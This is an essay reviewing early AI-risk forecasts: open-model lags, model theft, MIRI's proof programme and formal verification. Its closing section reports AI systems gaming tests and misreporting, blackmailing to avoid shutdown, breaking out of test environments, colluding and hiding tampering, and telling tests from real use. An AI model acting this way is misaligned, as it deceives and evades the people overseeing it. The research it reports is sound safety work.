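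Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the leaders can keep to themselves. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) adds that this gap had widened slightly since the previous October. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a similar figure based on a different index. In June, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, though the best closed model was by then well ahead of both.

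Other tests give longer lags. The UK government's AI institute found that the most capable open models were four to seven months behind in cyber skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in cyber skills and about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the figure from private benchmarks is probably more accurate.

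The same problem explains much of the disagreement about China. In April 2026 a Stanford report put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 per cent apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Weeks later, a US government agency tested DeepSeek's new V4 Pro and judged it about eight months behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the model did worse in the agency's private tests than in DeepSeek's own account. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi-K3, the largest open-weight model yet. It beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Epoch AI, which has the longest record, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that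 Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

Prices fall quickly too. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. At that rate, matching a leader's new score six months later costs little more than a quarter as much. Any particular ability soon stops giving the leader power over competitors, so it has to keep developing new ones.

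The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. The four-month lag corresponded to eight points on Epoch AI's index. If the leaders now gain eight points every four months, they are improving by about 24 points a year, up from the 14 points a year that Epoch AI had found earlier. This is a rough calculation, because scores jump when new models are released, but it suggests that followers could copy as promptly as ever and still fall further behind in ability.

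### Why a small lead could grow

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued from historical cases that one project might dominate even if takeoff was slow. Kokotajlo later said the argument contained a big mistake. But his conclusion may still be right, and the equation for self-improvement shows one way it could be.

If software efficiency takes six months to double at first, and a follower takes exactly the same path three months behind, the leader's software starts out about 1.4 times as efficient. How that lead changes depends on r, which measures how strongly each improvement speeds up the next. If r is 2, the follower has completed only five doublings by the time the leader has completed ten, so the leader's software is 32 times as efficient. If r is 0.8, the advantage shrinks to 1.2 times. Nobody yet knows the value of r, so it is unclear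 whether today's leads of a few months are trivial.

The calculation assumes that nothing leaks, which has been a poor assumption so far but may be becoming more accurate. All the measured lags compare models that outsiders can test. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Rivals can't train on the answers of a model they can't query. If a company used such a model for its own research and sold only weaker ones, it would keep the benefit of the feedback loop and close off one of the main ways followers catch up.

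That would put the companies with such models ahead of everyone else, but not necessarily ahead of each other. Anthropic's full proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 45 days after OpenAI's partial result, a rare indication of how far apart their internal models are. One mathematics problem is thin evidence, but it doesn't suggest that either company is far ahead of the other.

A leader's compute is harder to copy than its ideas. The Epoch Brief reports that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out, and that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than supply capacity. A company that owns scarce chips can reserve them for its own research, and a follower who learns the leader's methods may be unable to use them at scale. But several companies own these chips, and they depend on each other. Google rents chips to Anthropic and owns part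 of it. Hanson's 2008 list of factors affecting how far a winner pulls ahead included both kinds of tie: suppliers share in a customer's gains, and firms that own stakes in each other care less about which of them wins.

A rival could close the gap overnight by stealing the leading model. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic project and still needed four years to catch up, partly because it had to build an industry to make the plutonium. A trained model is a file that can be copied. Kimi-K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and at one byte each, a model of that size would take about six hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The thief would need a data centre to run it, but a large state or company already has one.

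Defenders can slow the copying by limiting how fast data leaves their systems, as Anthropic has done since 2025. At one megabit a second, the same file would take more than eight months to copy, by which time an open-weight model might be as good. A stolen copy also stops improving unless the thief can do the research to improve it, so theft narrows a lead for a while but doesn't reduce the leader's compute or staff.

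### One company, one model or one government

The claim that one system will dominate can mean quite different things, the simplest being that one company wins. Yudkowsky expected this because he thought improvements would stay inside the project that made them. That reason has *failed*, since improvements have spread across the industry within months. Bostrom's forecast was conditional on a takeoff and remains *open*. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft on whether to expect one dominant AI or several, states the condition much as Bostrom did, with the outcome depending on how fast the first system gains power relative to how long the next one takes to arrive. At the pace of the past three years, the leaders would stay close together, but at ten times that pace, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's rate.

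Another possibility is that a single model dominates by running as millions of copies. In 2014, Grace pointed out that such a model could do more than all of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different people would control the copies and use them for different ends. Companies now sell AI this way, so one copy of a model may be helping a bank find fraud while another helps a customer dispute a charge from the same bank. Bostrom had imagined an AI whose parts are perfectly loyal to the whole, with no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach. Copies of a model share the same weights, and so probably many habits and flaws, but they follow the instructions of whoever is using them.

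Eric Drexler, whose ideas about nanotechnology inspired the machines in the early scenarios, offered the fullest alternative to a single AI agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a world of many AI services, each doing a bounded job such as translating a text or designing a part. Some services develop new ones, so AI can improve AI across a whole industry without any one system rewriting itself or pursuing its own goals. People could then use superintelligent abilities without creating a superintelligent agent.

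When Drexler reviewed the report in 2023, he thought its general picture fitted events quite well, although language models had turned out very different from anything he had anticipated. His judgement seems fair as a description of how companies build and sell AI. But most of the services come from a few general models, as Yudkowsky's toaster argument implied, and the jobs are becoming less bounded. An agent that works for a day on a loosely worded request has to make many decisions its user never specified. The claim that one AI would outclass all others and act as a unit has *held in part*. A few general models now do a wide variety of work in parallel, but none dominates and the copies don't act together.

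The last meaning is a singleton in the strict sense, a world with one authority at the top. No singleton exists today. Bostrom said only that one would probably form eventually, so this forecast is *open* and could stay open for centuries.

Recent versions of the idea usually give the leading role to a country. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), holds that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage and treats China as a serious contender for it. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares such an advantage to the American nuclear monopoly, but points out that if everyone can see that America will have superintelligence three months before China, China has a reason to do something drastic first, such as attacking American data centres. The early scenarios avoided this problem because nobody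 outside the project knew the takeoff was happening. A takeoff visible in quarterly accounts and public benchmarks gives other governments a chance to intervene before anyone's advantage is decisive.

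## Can an AI be proved friendly?

Governments can intervene in a takeoff only if it is slow enough for them to notice. Yudkowsky expected one too fast to interrupt, so he wanted the designers to know before launch that their AI had good goals and would keep them.

Yudkowsky had not always worried about this. In March 1999, he wrote that with enough superintelligence, people would arrive at the same truth whatever ideas they started with. The next year he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a history of its strategy, MIRI (2024) recalls that it first wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because it assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. It says it turned to the problem of giving AI good goals in about 2003.

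### What exactly was to be proved?

In *Creating Friendly AI*, published in 2001, Yudkowsky imagined a perfect Friendly AI that creates zero risk and does the friendly thing even if all its programmers are wrong about what that is. He presented this as an ideal to picture before considering tradeoffs. In the design he proposed, the AI would treat its goals as uncertain guesses at what its programmers meant, which would give it a reason to accept their corrections. The design did not involve a proof that the AI would be friendly.

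A year later Eugen Leitl, another member of the Extropians list, objected that nobody could control how a self-improving AI would grow. Yudkowsky replied, "I do not assert I can constrain the unknowable." He took responsibility only for making sure that things went as well with a Friendly AI as they would with any group of humans. He also wanted the AI to learn how people reach their moral views, because the views themselves keep changing.

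*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) turned that idea into a goal. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes agreed. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) argued for such an indirect goal on the grounds that an AI with values fixed in 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

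Extrapolated volition was a proposal about which goal to give an AI. The proof was about whether the AI would keep its goal, whatever it was, while rewriting itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues used Deep Blue to explain the limits of such a proof. Nobody can prove by inspecting the program that it will beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. The researchers hoped for similar guarantees about what an AI is trying to do, given what it knows, but said they could not guarantee the final outcome.

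They wanted proof because an AI might make a million changes to its code, one after another. If each change has an independent probability p of ruining the AI's goals, the chance that the goals survive N changes is

(1 − p)^N

If an AI makes a million independent changes to itself, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance that none fails is only 37 per cent. Keeping the total risk below 1 per cent requires a failure chance of about one in 100 million per change. To show this by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, the AI would need some 300 million trials without a failure for every change. Risk doesn't accumulate in this way with proofs. If the axioms are true, all million proofs are sound, and if an axiom is false, there is one shared flaw to find. Yudkowsky gave this reason in 2013 for wanting something like proof, and he denied that he wanted a feeling of absolute safety.

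In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel saw two obstacles to a "provably Friendly" AI. The mathematics would probably require dramatic advances in several fields, and defining friendliness formally was harder than it might seem.

### The Löbian obstacle

Another obstacle appeared as soon as researchers wrote the problem down. Take a formal system T that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let □P stand for "T proves P". One would like T to trust itself, meaning that it can prove □P → P: if T proves P, then P is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that it can do this only where the trust is useless:

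if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P

If a formal system could prove that any proof it had of "2 + 2 = 5" would be sound, it would also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. A consistent system therefore can't prove that all its own proofs are sound.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, showed why this matters for an AI that builds a better version of itself. They wanted agents that "tile", which means that each one approves a successor of much the same design with the same goal G. The obvious way to build such an agent fails at the last of four steps:

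1. The parent does something only if it can prove in T that doing so achieves G.
2. The successor will follow the same rule. So for any action b that the successor takes, the parent knows that T proves "b achieves G".
3. To approve the successor, the parent needs to know that b really does achieve G. It therefore needs □(b achieves G) → (b achieves G), for every b the successor might choose.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for those actions where T already proves "b achieves G".

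So the parent would have to check each of the successor's possible actions itself. That defeats the purpose of building a smarter successor, which is to find actions the parent could not have worked out.

Human mathematicians get round this by believing that arithmetic is sound, which amounts to adding an axiom. An agent can do the same by reasoning in T₁, which is T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. It can then approve a successor that reasons in T₀, but that successor is logically weaker and can't approve one like itself. The institute was planning for a million generations, and an agent that starts with a hundred such layers runs out after a hundred.

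Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial solutions. One uses an endless descending sequence of systems, each able to prove the next one sound. In another, the agent reasons about an unspecified finite number κ and trusts its successor only at level κ − 1. The written rule then looks the same in each generation, though the trust is still limited. They extended the results to some environments that the agent only partly knows. The main problem stayed open for agents that work with probabilities or have limited computing power, which includes any real AI.

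In the post announcing the paper, Yudkowsky conceded that its model was very far from how a realistic AI would work. He defended it by analogy with chess, arguing that someone who can't say how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power has not understood the game and has no hope of writing a program that plays well on a real computer. A commenter replied that the paper's model might be one of 10^10 equally plausible models of AI, and that it would be better to wait until people could see what advanced AI looked like and then work out how to make that kind safe. Deep learning has supported the commenter's first point, but it is still unknown whether waiting left enough time for that safety work.

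Probabilities offer a way past Löb's theorem, since an agent that uses them never has to be certain that its successor is right. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, showed how a program could give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not yet proved or disproved. The program runs an imaginary market in which simple trading programs buy and sell shares in statements. A share pays 1 if the statement proves true and nothing if it proves false. The program sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited loss, and it uses the prices as its probabilities. If no fast method can predict some remote digit of π, for example, the probability of each possible digit should settle at about 10 per cent.

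Such a program also comes to trust its own later judgement. For a statement φ, roughly,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) ≥ p) ≥ p

If the algorithm learned that it would later give the statement φ a probability of 90 per cent or more, it would give φ about 90 per cent or more today. This is close to the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for an agent that insists on proof. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and it does not cover goals. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's director, valued the work as a clue to why people use words like "probably" about mathematics, but said it was "not a full answer".

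In later work on goals, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, twelve years after the original paper. But dropping certainty may bring back the problem that made the programme's founders want proof, because if an agent accepts each successor with a small independent doubt, the doubts accumulate over a million steps.

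### Why MIRI gave it up

MIRI never announced that it had failed to get around Löb's theorem. In the same 2018 post, Soares wrote that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, and that a paper on it would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually." By then MIRI had shifted its hopes to a new line of research that it had started in 2017 and kept mostly secret.

Its members thought that a very capable AI built on the principles of 2018 would be "too opaque to align in practice". So they looked for a replacement for gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains a neural network. They wanted a method that was just as widely applicable but transparent from the start. It did not have to compete with deep learning on speed or cost, and Soares warned that it would not be classifying pictures of cats any time soon. Much of the code was in Haskell,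 a programming language popular with mathematicians.

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported "limited progress" on its 2017 research directions, and the *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling them back. According to MIRI, Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was referring to the 2017 directions, though people sometimes quote his words as a verdict on the older mathematical programme, which continued at a small scale.

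The larger retreat came in 2023, when MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities and began to argue for an international halt to work on smarter-than-human AI. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and politicians had responded to its warnings better than it expected. Soares and Yudkowsky went further than the institute. According to MIRI, both think people should not attempt the technical problem at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make humans smarter. In December 2024, a MIRI staff member replying to a post by Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum said that some alignment research continued, "though much less than before".

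The programme needed understanding to come before capability. In 2018, Soares warned that developers might build AI by brute force without understanding it, much as evolution had produced human intelligence. Yudkowsky had seen the same danger in 2001. Alex_Altair's *Creating Friendly AI* summarises his text from that year as saying that more computing power lets programmers with less understanding build AI, but does not help them as much to make it friendly. That forecast held and is one of the better predictions of its period, although Yudkowsky went on expecting a small team with deep understanding to build AI first.

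### What can be proved about a neural network?

A proof that an AI will keep its goal has to refer to a statement of that goal. Deep Blue's programmers had written down how to score a chess position in a form anyone could read, but a language model contains no such written statement of its goal.

A dispute between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard helps to explain why. Yudkowsky's chapter for the 2008 book used Hibbard's proposal, which relied on reinforcement learning, as an example of technical failure. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one kind of neural network. Hibbard argued that reinforcement learning is only a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. That describes training accurately, because a separate program computes the reward. But developers don't release the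 reward with the model. After training, whatever motives the model has are mixed in with everything else in its weights, and they may differ from the reward.

The agent in the tiling problem also writes its successor and can reason about the code line by line. Today an AI helps people train the next model, but neither can work out from the training program what the new weights will do, so people have to test them. Yudkowsky's calculation of compounding risk still applies, but with far fewer steps. Twenty generations of models with a 1 per cent risk each would give a total risk of about 18 per cent.

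Mathematicians can prove some things about trained networks. The best-known examples are the networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. Each has 300 artificial neurons and about 13,000 weights, and takes in five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. Every neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero, so there are up to 2^300 combinations, more than a computer could ever try. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, introduced a way to rule out most of them in bulk. It proved, for instance, that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for "clear of conflict" always stays within a set bound. Some of the proofs took hours, and a language model with 500 billion weights is nearly 40 million times as large as one of these networks.

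Weaker guarantees are possible for larger networks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter classified many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and took a majority vote. They used the margin of the vote to calculate how much someone would have to alter the image to change the result. With a network of about 25 million weights, they guaranteed the right label for 49 per cent of ImageNet test images. The guarantee covers changes no larger than moving one colour value in one pixel by half its range, or an equivalent change spread over the picture. It has a small chance of being wrong because the vote uses only a sample of the possible noise.

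Transformers are harder to prove things about. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) proved minimum levels of accuracy for 151 small transformers whose only task was to pick the largest of a few numbers. Understanding how a network did the task let them shorten the proof, which suggests that proofs about large models will require better explanations of how those models work.

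A much faster method would still face Goertzel's second obstacle. The image guarantee can be stated exactly: for every image x′ within a distance ε of x, the network gives x′ the same label as x. "The model never helps anyone do serious harm" can't be stated this way, because harm depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they do next. A model may have learned a great deal about what people count as harm, but that knowledge is stored in its weights, where a proof checker can't use it.

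### Proofs about the world instead of the mind

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed a way round the unreadable goal. They combine three things: a mathematical model of the part of the world the AI will affect, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's plan meets the specification. The proof puts a limit on risk:

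P(harm, given the plan and the world model) ≤ ε

This reverses the promise of 2010, when Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped to guarantee what an AI was trying to do but made no promises about results. Dalrymple and colleagues want to guarantee the results themselves, as far as the world model is right. They don't need to know what the AI is trying to do, so an untrusted system can propose both the plan and the proof, as long as the program that checks the proof is small enough for people to trust.

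Control engineers already use proofs of this kind. To show that a power grid recovers after a disturbance, they look for a function V of the grid's state that is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step,

V(next state) < V(present state)

the grid keeps moving back towards where it should be. Finding a suitable V can be very hard, but checking one is much easier. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, describes a modern version in which a neural network learns V for systems too complicated for a person to write it by hand.

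The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of risky research, put £59 million into this approach under Dalrymple's direction. ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would vet what other AIs do, with safety guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. The programme began in mid-2024 and runs to the end of 2027.

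ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has changed a good deal since. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop specialised machine learning, and paid up to five teams to prepare full proposals. It then cancelled that part and moved the money into software tools for writing and checking proofs, because general-purpose AI had improved quickly. It also dropped a planned round of applications in physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity. According to the programme's page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that risky, dual-use AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser. Ammann writes that early international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

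Critics commonly doubted that companies selling chatbots that can do almost anything would accept a system that approves only plans it can prove safe. So far the critics have been right, and the programme no longer depends on companies accepting such a system.

Andrew Dickson made a more basic objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only as well as the symbols describe it. Nobody has a model of human biology good enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless, or the measurements to put into one. Supporters reply that the world model can include its own uncertainty, and that they would start with limited tasks. Ammann's plan adds a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions, and a simple backup controller that takes over if they diverge. This is a good answer for a power grid, which has a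 known safe state to return to, but not for an AI that advises millions of people, since no backup controller exists for conversations.

### What changes when proof is cheap?

Goertzel's first obstacle, the mathematics, looks much smaller than it did. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents working under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic published the proof in September 2026. In October, the company Axiom Math published a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

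A reader doesn't have to trust those agents. In a system such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel is sound, the reader only has to check that the theorem's statement is the right one. This takes a minute for Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The classification of finite simple groups needs more care, because the reader must also check the definitions of 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions.

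Easier proofs should matter first for software. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues finished a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof covered 8,700 lines of code and took about 20 person-years. Ammann notes that verified components including seL4 later held up when expert hackers attacked real systems that used them, including a helicopter. If AI agents can produce such proofs in days, developers could verify the software that confines an AI, guards its weights or controls what it may access. Verified confinement software would remove one way for an AI to escape, but the AI might still persuade someone to let it out.

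Specifications are harder to get right than they look. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that each number in the output be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Experts make subtler omissions. The seL4 proof covered what the code computes but not how long the processor takes to do it. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that steal secrets by measuring such timings.

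AI can draft specifications too, and can search for cases that a draft gets wrong, but somebody then has to judge whether the draft matches what people meant. That takes a few minutes for a sorting program, but nobody knows how to begin for "do what humanity would want if it knew more". Ammann expects trust to become concentrated in the specifications and assumptions as machines take over the proving, and is funding tools to help people audit them. Faster proving also doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle, which limits what a consistent system can prove at any speed.

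The plan to prove an AI's goals safe before launching it has *failed* as a prediction of how advanced AI would arrive, because companies have released every leading model based on tests rather than proofs. The claim behind the plan, that a superintelligence without proof or a similar assurance would lead to disaster, is still *open* because nobody has built one yet.

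## Which predicted dangers have appeared in trained models?

Companies that rely on tests to decide whether to release a model learn how it behaves by observing it. By December 2026, they and outside testers had observed enough to check the early writers' predictions about behaviour.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued for the orthogonality thesis. If it is right, making a system cleverer does nothing to improve its aims. The same paper set out instrumental convergence, for which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already given the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Omohundro imagined a robot built only to play chess. Without special precautions, he wrote, it "will resist being turned off", and will try to break into other machines and copy itself. The reasoning fits on one line. For almost any goal G,

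P(G | the agent keeps running) > P(G | someone switches it off)

so an agent that does whatever makes G more likely will try to keep running. Replace "keeps running" with "has more computers" or "has the password", and the same argument covers resources and access.

Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes perverse fulfilment, in which a machine grants a request in a way the person would hate. A man asks a wishing device to get his mother out of a burning building, and an explosion throws her out. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives another example, in which an AI told to make people smile paralyses their faces into smiles. The book also describes the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise stop it, and strikes once it is strong enough to win.

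The evidence comes from three kinds of setting. Some tests put a model in an invented situation that tempts it to misbehave, which shows what it might do but not how often it will. Misbehaviour has also appeared in tests meant only to measure a skill. Reports from ordinary use are the most realistic evidence, though they are also the least complete.

### Cheating

Perverse fulfilment has turned up nearly everywhere people have looked for it. The security start-up Gray Swan gives AI agents ordinary tasks that leave room for cheating, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) describes one of these scenarios in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. An agent asked to free up space in a shared store did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished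 without reporting it.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5), but they can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

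The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer systems while keeping to set rules. Every model tested in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* sometimes tried to break those rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) gives the rates of attempted cheating over 475 runs per model: 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7. These are minimum figures, since AISI's automated monitor may have missed some attempts. In one task, which a set-up mistake had made impossible, the model kept trying until it set off a security alert in AISI's own systems.

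The models broke AISI's rules even though the rules were part of their instructions, so they were not taking instructions too literally, as a fairy-tale genie does. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The harshest set included a list of forbidden behaviours and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed by cheating under the harshest instructions, and four cheated more after a warning than without one.

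Training explains this better than literalism does, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well. Suppose honest work on a hard task succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and a shortcut passes the scoring without doing the work 90 per cent of the time. The shortcut is then rewarded four and a half times as often. OpenAI found something similar when it investigated its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents in one training run increasingly exploited their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and training sometimes rewarded them for it.

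Trained models have fulfilled goals in ways their designers did not intend, as the early writers predicted. Those writers mostly expected the fault to lie in the goal people wrote down, but much of it seems to lie in what training happened to reward.

The same figures are relevant to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which claims only that almost any combination of intelligence and goals is possible. AISI saw no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how much it cheated, and thought that the details of training mattered a lot. The thesis has held as far as anyone can test it. In practice, though, intelligence and goals are not independent, because a model that learns its abilities from human writing also learns human norms from it, along with many stories about murderous robots.

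### Staying on and getting access

Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes an experiment by Palisade Research that partly tested Omohundro's predictions about a chess robot. The researchers told models to beat a chess engine far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88 per cent of runs and never won fairly. The earlier o1-preview tried to tamper in 36 per cent of 123 runs. Interfering with the computer was a means of winning, as Omohundro predicted, but the experiment did not test whether the models would resist being switched off.

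Anthropic did test that in 2025, with invented scenarios in which a model could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, its researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the blackmail. They note that the Claude 4 models' safety training consisted mostly of conversations without tools. They concluded that in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned from text, and treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI.

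At least some of the blackmail probably came from the model playing a part and not from working out how to survive, though the engineer would be harmed either way. Two results support this. In one scenario, the model misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude, an effect that Omohundro's inequality doesn't predict because it has no term for the AI's name. The blackmail rate also fell from 65 to 19 per cent after training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Anthropic's shorter account, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, gives a blackmail rate of up to 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and zero for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5.

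When nobody was trying to tempt them, agents have sought access more than survival. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skill when some of them broke out of the test environment. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to fool the test's scorer. Some tampered with OpenAI's own systems and tried to conceal this, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026). OpenAI says they were trying to complete the test. If so, this is the clearest case yet of Bostrom's thesis, since the agents sought allies, access and secrecy as means to a mundane goal.

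METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, most from before the summer of 2026, and leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. In 25 of the cases, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, and METR judged that none was close to being able to withstand a serious effort to shut it down. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more cases, which involved financial, medical and government data (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards, so the actual number of incidents is probably higher than any count of known ones.

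Most complaints from ordinary users are more mundane. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports, which an AI classifier sorted and nobody has verified. Agents were overeager in 43 per cent of them and gained unauthorised access in 7 per cent. About 3 per cent describe severe harm. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 698 cases of apparent scheming in more than 180,000 transcripts shared online. That is about 0.4 per cent, but the sample is skewed because people share the transcripts that surprise them. OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's use of agents is less selective. According to AiNews, it produced roughly 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests, and none at the level OpenAI reserves for dangers such as coherent scheming.

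The prediction of instrumental convergence has partly held. Agents seize access when it helps with a task, but outside invented scenarios there is little evidence that they try to survive or accumulate resources once the task is over.

### Is good behaviour evidence of anything?

A treacherous AI has to know when people are watching it. In *Measuring alignment eval tells* (November 2026), Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor of METR had AI agents investigate 36 tests of capability and 19 of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

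Models can also act on such clues. METR planted fake labels in some of GPT-5's tasks. In the result Ivanov quotes, the model refused more often when a label marked the task as a test of dangerous hacking skills, but it rarely mentioned the label's influence in its final answer.

This makes falling rates of misbehaviour hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent. Anthropic may have trained the newer model better, or the newer model may be better at spotting a test. Bostrom foresaw the difficulty. In his story, accidents become rarer as AIs become smarter, so everyone concludes that smarter AIs are safer, and the conclusion is correct until the day of the turn. Good's weight of evidence shows why good behaviour would not help:

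W = log [ P(good behaviour | treacherous) / P(good behaviour | trustworthy) ] ≈ log 1 = 0

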